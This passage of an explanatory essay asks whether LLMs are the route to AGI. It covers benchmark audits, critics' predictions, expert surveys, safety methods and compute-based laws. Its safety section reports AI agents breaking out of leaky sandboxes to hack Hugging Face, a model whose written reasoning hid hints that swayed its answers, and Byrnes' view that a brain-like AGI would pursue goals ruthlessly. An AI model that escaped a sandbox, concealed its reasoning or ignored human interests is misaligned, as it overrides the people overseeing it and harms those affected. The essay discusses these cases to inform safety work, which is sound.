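In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the test's 500 problems. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, for instance by requiring details that the problem never mentioned. The share in the whole test is probably lower, since the auditors chose problems that models often failed. Still, those 82 problems make up 16% of the test, so a model could have lost many points for correct work.

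The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which raises scores. Critics who took failures on the test as a sign of what LLMs can't do could have been wrong, as could enthusiasts who took the successes at face value. OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured progress in programming.

Secret problems are one remedy. Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě* reports that when Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index with a large share of secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks, the scores of open models from China fell by tens of per cent overnight, although the models had not changed. Their developers may have trained them on material too close to the old questions, or the models may be bad at ambiguous tasks.

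Companies also choose which of their own results to publish. The Next Web reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its Astra announcement after publishing it. The published rate of invented facts went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. A researcher at another company told Fortune that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because people are still deciding on the version, harness and grading.

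### Was the prediction wrong, or did the route change?

GPT-4o scored 5% on Chollet's first test, and o3 scored 76% a few months later. Chollet called o3 a genuine breakthrough but didn't concede that he had been wrong about LLMs. He guessed, without access to o3's internals, that it was doing something new by searching through possible chains of thought for one that solves the puzzle. OpenAI's researchers instead described o3 as an ordinary model that they had trained further with reinforcement learning.

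Marcus makes a similar argument about newer systems. In a November 2026 interview covered by Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), he says that companies have surrounded their LLMs with conventional programs since late 2023, and that nobody wants to admit it. He had called for a hybrid of neural networks and symbols in 2022. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. The program around the model had more than 500,000 lines, and one study estimated that 98.4% of them were infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out.

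That is a lot of ordinary code, but it isn't obviously the kind of hybrid that symbolic AI promised. The old expert systems contained rules about medicine or computers that specialists supplied. According to Infobae, the program around today's models handles permissions, tools and memory but contains no knowledge of the subject, which the model provides. Astra's symbolic notes also differ from what most symbolic researchers had in mind, because a network trained on text and rewards developed the notation and nobody programmed it.

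In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program for ARC-AGI-2 that uses no neural network and searches for short rules that fit the examples. On the public puzzles, it scores 13.33% at a cost of $0.000035 a puzzle, both far below the figures for the best LLMs. A hybrid of this program and a neural network that had won an earlier contest scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. Case and Danger take this as evidence that the two approaches work better together.

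A rough comparison of ARC-AGI-3 results shows that both the model and the harness made a large difference. OpenAI's score rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% with Astra, using the same standard harness. Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to completing every level when it ran in a different harness built by Nvidia.

Whether the critics' predictions failed therefore depends on what they predicted:

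- "Making text-trained networks larger will not be enough." This has held up well. Even the companies that once emphasised size now spend heavily on reinforcement learning.
- "No system built around an LLM will cope with new kinds of puzzle." This has failed, at least for puzzles and games.
- "LLMs are a dead end." Nobody can say, because the sentence doesn't specify how much engineers may change before the result stops being an LLM.

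If a new training method counts as a new route, then o3 took one. But by that standard nearly every new model does, and a prediction about LLMs could never fail. Critics who accept no later system as a test of their claim are no longer making a prediction. Enthusiasts are tempted to make the opposite error and cite Astra as proof that predicting text was enough all along.

### How to word a prediction that can fail

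A useful prediction specifies in advance which parts of the system may change, what tools and notes the system may use, how well people do on the same task, and the deadline. The tasks should be new, so that nobody can train on them. If the prediction is meant to be about LLMs in particular, some other kind of system should plausibly be able to do the tasks.

At the end of 2024, Miles Brundage bet Marcus that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film and writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs. Marcus wrote in September 2026 that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet done any of them. The bet has a deadline, a threshold and judges, but it covers AI of every kind, so if Marcus wins, LeCun's and Sutton's approaches will have missed the threshold along with LLMs.

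Continual learning is probably the critics' best remaining example, since released models still have fixed parameters. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that Hassabis, who is optimistic about AGI, lists it among the unsolved problems, along with memory and consistent reasoning. Astra does learn the rules of a game while playing it, but a game lasts hundreds of moves, and an accountant may need years to learn a firm's habits. It is an open question whether good notes can replace parameter changes over years.

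Memory has improved more, thanks to saved notes. Astra's score was more than a third lower when it had to rely on its own notes, which suggests that choosing what to write down is still difficult. Over long conversations, assistants still lose track of details or fail to connect them.

Robotics is the hardest case to judge. In 2023 Google DeepMind built RT-2 by taking a model trained on text and images from the web and training it further to produce robot movements as tokens. RT-2 succeeded at 62% of tasks in unfamiliar conditions, against 32% for an earlier robot model without that web training. This was evidence that knowledge from the web can help a robot, which would be surprising if LeCun's argument were right. But three years later, still no robot can do the housework in a stranger's home.

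The table gives examples of predictions that could fail. They illustrate the wording, and the dates and thresholds are arbitrary.

| Ability | Too vague to test | Testable |
|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | LLMs can't really learn | By the end of 2028, no agent whose LLM has fixed parameters will improve as much as the median new employee over 60 days in an unfamiliar office job, even with unlimited notes |
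| Memory | LLMs have no real memory | By the end of 2027, no such agent will answer questions about 500 hours of shared work as accurately as a colleague who was there, if both have only their own notes |
| Robotics | LLMs don't understand the physical world | By the end of 2029, no robot whose controller began as a language model will cook a simple meal in eight out of ten unfamiliar kitchens |

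The first prediction deliberately allows the agent to use notes. If an agent with fixed parameters passed, a critic could still say that it hadn't properly learned, but not that it couldn't do the job. If only agents with changing parameters passed, that would be good evidence that fixed parameters were the obstacle. It would not be good evidence that LLMs were the obstacle, because engineers can keep training an LLM after release.

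Testing LeCun's explanation for the robot prediction requires comparing different kinds of robot. If no robot of any kind can cook in an unfamiliar kitchen by 2029, the cause may be hands, batteries or a lack of robot data. His explanation would gain support if a robot with a JEPA could do so and robots with language models, given similar hardware and money, could not.

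## What changes if LLMs are not the route to AGI?

Most AI researchers who answered the question in a 2025 survey doubted that scaling up today's methods would produce AGI. Most experts in a 2026 survey expected AGI before 2100. The surveys asked different questions, so both groups could be right.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, ran the first survey for its report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025). Of the respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported this as a judgment about scaling up LLMs, but "current AI approaches" includes more than LLMs. The question was also only about scaling, so someone who thinks that an LLM with a new kind of memory would become AGI could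 consistently have answered "very unlikely".

About two-thirds of the survey's 475 respondents worked in universities, and a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% may come from far fewer than 475 people. The survey also took place before most of the models discussed in this debate existed.

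Other parts of the report suggest that the doubts were mainly about methods. Among respondents who estimated how much of human-level reasoning would require symbolic techniques, 61.8% said at least half. According to the chapter on embodied AI, there are "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to building agents that perform at a human level. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* notes that the report lists long-term planning, continual learning and memory for events among the weaknesses of current systems. New methods might solve each of these problems.

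### An 80% chance, and a median of 2050

The second survey appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May 2026, the institute asked a panel of AI scientists, economists and other experts how likely more than half the panel was to agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median answer was 80%. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate predictions, also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

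The dates apply only if the panel eventually agrees. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't, the experts' figures imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These estimates are approximate because each of the experts' figures is the median of many people's answers.

The question is also about what panellists will say, so someone who expects AGI in 2040, followed by ten years of argument about whether it counts, should answer 2050. The institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the panel, after readers found an error in how it described the answers to a question of this kind.

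To count as AGI under the survey's definition, a system must be on sale and outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. A system could meet the working definition of AGI years before it met the survey's.

Some evidence suggests that the panel underestimates how fast AI will progress. The institute asked for forecasts of the longest software task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for one of Anthropic's models. This is a reason not to treat the panel's dates as cautious lower limits, though it doesn't show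 that the panel is wrong about 2050.

The two surveys are compatible because one covers a single method and the other covers any method. A person could give scaling alone a 15% chance of producing AGI and still think AGI 80% likely by 2100, if other routes, or LLMs with something added, account for the rest. *Frozen skills aren't general intelligence*, a blog post against scaling, for example, claims that AI can't learn from video nearly as well as LLMs learn from text and that more computing power won't solve this, but grants that "everything will be solved eventually, barring catastrophe".

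Barnett asked forecasters on the site Metaculus, *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* The median probability given by 267 forecasters was 95%, and the mean was about 85%, so a minority strongly disagreed. Deep learning includes both LLMs and LeCun's alternative, so the forecast doesn't favour either.

### Five researchers on both questions

The table gives the views of five researchers on whether and when machines will reach human-level intelligence, and on whether LLMs will get them there.

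| Researcher | Human-level AI | The role of LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Possible, but not next year | A different approach is needed |
| Hassabis | Within two to three years | Part of the answer, with one or two more breakthroughs |
| Sutton | Eventually, with no date | The wrong starting point |
| Marcus | Possible, but he has bet against AI doing eight of ten hard tasks by the end of 2027 | Useful only in combination with symbolic methods |
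| Amodei | "Nobel-level" research in several fields by about January 2028 | Models like Anthropic's are enough, or nearly so |

LeCun's wording has varied. At Davos in January 2026, he said that nobody would reach human-level intelligence by training LLMs or by training on text alone (Kahn, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, 2026). By June he was making the much weaker claim that better language models could be one path forward, though "kind of a slow way" (Observer, *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race*, 2026). In October he told an audience in Seoul that the next breakthrough would come from world models, which would be compatible with either claim (IT之家, *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026).

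He hopes that world models could lead "perhaps all the way to human intelligence", but he told the June audience not to expect "a country of geniuses in a data center next year". That phrase comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who forecast at Davos that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and do Nobel-level research within two. The first forecast can be checked in January 2027.

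Hassabis's forecast has moved the most. In December 2025 he thought AGI could be five to ten years away, and at Davos he gave it a 50% chance within the decade. By May 2026 he was suggesting about 2030, and Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* reports that he now expects it within two to three years. The middle of his range has moved from about 2033 to about 2029 in less than a year. Tom's Guide urges caution because Hassabis has acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments and the public take AGI more seriously.

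At Davos, Hassabis and LeCun both said today's LLMs would not become AGI as they are. Hassabis's date for AGI is still much closer to Amodei's than to any LeCun has suggested, because Hassabis expects researchers to find the missing pieces quickly and add them to existing models. A forecast therefore needs a separate estimate of how long the missing pieces will take.

### Why "not LLMs" doesn't mean "not soon"

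If progress on LLMs stalls, anyone who expected AGI by 2030 only because of LLMs should expect it later. As the example with routes A and B showed, one route's failure can also lower the odds that another succeeds. How much later AGI would come depends on how advanced the alternatives are and how much they can reuse from the LLM industry.

Developers of a different kind of neural network could reuse the chips, data centres and training software that companies bought or built for LLMs, along with many of the engineers' skills. New methods have sometimes spread quickly. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, and training models to reason in writing sharply raised scores on Chollet's first test within a year.

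Investors disappointed by LLMs might fund other approaches or abandon AI altogether. In the first case, LeCun might find it easier to hire people. He complains that everybody in Silicon Valley is "digging the same trench", and his company's $1.03 billion is little compared with what its rivals spend. But AAAI notes that the field has already gone through several "winters" after promising too much.

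LLMs could also help researchers find a different route to AGI. An agent that can write and test code for a new LLM can do the same for a world model. The evidence so far comes largely from AI companies. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. But Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and the company also said in September that it had found no sustained doubling of progress.

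A calculation shows why these two findings are consistent. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI instantly finishes 26 days' worth of the work. The other 74 days remain, so the project goes 100/74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Doubling the speed would mean handing over half the work, even if AI finished it instantly. Real research is less rigid, since cheap agents can run experiments that nobody would have had time for. But experiments have to wait for chips, and people have to decide which results to trust.

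Finding a new route may be harder to automate than improving an old one, because engineers can measure within days whether a change makes an LLM better, whereas a new approach may look worse than the old one for years. According to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), Hassabis has proposed a test that comes closer to the ability required, which is whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1901 could make Einstein's discoveries of 1905. An LLM that failed this test could still speed up the search by doing routine experiments for people with better ideas. LLMs could therefore bring AGI sooner even if the critics are right that they will never become AGI themselves.

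### Safety methods that depend on language

Much current safety work relies on LLMs writing out their reasoning in human language and learning human concepts from human text. A system built by another route might do neither.

Since transformers do long chains of reasoning partly in the text they write, a person or another model can check that text for signs of trouble. In 2025, Tomek Korbak and colleagues from several AI companies and research institutes called this a "new and fragile opportunity". They warned that developers could lose it by switching to models that reason in lists of numbers. Even now, the written reasoning isn't fully reliable. In an experiment Anthropic published that year, researchers slipped hints into questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. LeCun's JEPA makes its predictions in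 lists of numbers, so its plans would come with no text to read.

Developers also steer LLMs with instructions in plain English. AAAI gives the example of telling a model to choose the response that sounds most like something a wise and peaceful person such as Gandhi might say. This can work only because the model was trained on a great deal of text about Gandhi and people like him. A robot that had learned only from video and rewards wouldn't understand the instruction. AAAI calls steering by such instructions "extremely brittle" even for LLMs.

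The table sorts common safety methods by what they need.

| Method | What it needs | Would it work without an LLM? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought | Reasoning written in human language | No, unless the new system also writes out its reasoning |
| Steering with written principles | Concepts learned from human text | Only if the system also learns from text |
| Examining a network's internal activity | A network that researchers can record and alter | Partly, though they would have to adapt their tools |
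| Testing for dangerous abilities | Tasks that suit the system | Yes, with new tests |
| Sandboxes and limits on access | Control over the computers and networks it uses | Yes |
| Outside audits and incident reporting | Access, and people with a duty to report | Yes |

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun considers this and similar incidents "totally preventable" and blames them on "leaky" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to keep programs away from other computers. An OpenAI safety researcher also blames poor cybersecurity, but considers it one of the main reasons AI may do great harm.

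If they are right about the cause, better sandboxes would help with every kind of AI, including LeCun's. But preventable accidents can still happen, so their diagnosis is not a reason to be unconcerned. The attack also shows that LLM agents can do damage without being AGI, so work on controlling them would be worthwhile even if LLMs never led to AGI.

### Byrnes on brain-like AGI

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in two 2025 posts called *Foom & Doom* that reaching AGI by a different route would create a different safety problem. He doubts that LLMs will become AGI, and expects researchers instead to discover how the human brain learns and build something that learns in a similar way.

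His argument starts from how LLMs acquire their behaviour. When a text-trained LLM predicts that a person would write a certain word next, it writes that word, so its predictions about people become its own actions. If the people in its training text usually answer politely, it will tend to do the same. By contrast, a person who predicts that a colleague is about to shout doesn't start shouting. What people do depends on what they want, which grows out of built-in drives such as hunger, pain and the wish for approval.

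In a brain-like AGI, a reward function would take the place of those drives. The system would learn about the world and choose the plans it expected to bring the most reward. Byrnes thinks that nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that would make such a system care about people, and that by default it would pursue its goals ruthlessly. He therefore wants researchers to work out how human social instincts arise and whether something similar could be built into a machine, a problem that reading chains of thought would do little to solve.

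AAAI describes a closely related difficulty as the "King Midas problem", after the king who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. LeCun's proposed systems would have this problem too, since they would choose actions to minimise cost functions that engineers had at least partly specified. He regards this as an advantage because some of those functions could represent safety limits, but it is an advantage only if the engineers specify the right ones.

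One reply to Byrnes is that the difference he describes between LLMs and brain-like systems is shrinking. Companies now use a lot of reinforcement learning on LLMs, so their safety researchers already have to worry about badly chosen rewards. This makes LLM research more relevant to brain-like systems than his argument suggests, but the same training may also be removing some of the protection that imitation gave LLMs.

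Another reply is that a brain-like AGI could read, and would learn what people value from books. Byrnes distinguishes knowing what people value from caring about it. A successful swindler, for example, understands his victims well but does not care about them. Such knowledge would still be useful, because engineers could try to tie the system's goals to concepts it had already learned. They would need a reliable way to do this, though.

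The disagreement about speed is harder to settle. Byrnes guesses that once a brain-like system did anything impressive, 30 person-years of research or less might be enough to turn it into a superintelligence. That would leave very little time to develop new safety methods. In 2018 Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, made the usual case for gradual progress, which is that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will probably have built a slightly worse one, giving people time to react. The history of deep learning supports him, since thousands of researchers worked for more than a decade to get from the ImageNet network of 2012 to today's models. Byrnes can answer that they needed so long because they never found the brain's method, but nobody can test that answer until somebody finds the method.

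### Laws that count computation

Some AI laws apply only to models that took more than a certain amount of computation to train. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Lawmakers chose such thresholds when the most capable models also took the most computation to train, but that pattern might not hold for AGI reached by another route.

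The human brain offers a rough comparison. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ operations a second were more likely than not enough to match what the brain does. A person has lived for about 10⁹ seconds by the age of 30, so the total is

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

That is a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of California's. The estimate is very uncertain, since Carlsmith considered anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, which gives totals from 10²² to 10²⁶. The first brain-like system would probably be less efficient than a brain, and it would lack whatever evolution has built into people. Still, an AGI that learned about as efficiently as a person could stay below both thresholds.

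The European Commission can place a model in the systemic-risk category for other reasons, such as its abilities. But its guidelines for recognising a general-purpose model use two criteria: more than 10²³ operations, and the ability to generate language or to turn text into images or video. A world model that controlled robots might not meet the second. Other EU rules depend on what a system is used for, such as selecting job applicants, and apply whatever its architecture.

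California requires developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computation to report serious safety incidents. Developers of any kind of AI could report incidents, but the law would not require them to if their systems were trained with less computation than that.

Lawmakers could base these duties on a system's abilities instead. That would cover every route to AGI, but regulators would need tests they could trust and would have to decide what counts as the system. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score depended so heavily on the harness that an 80% threshold would have covered the model in one setup and exempted it in another. The computation used in training is easier to check, and a developer can estimate it before training begins.
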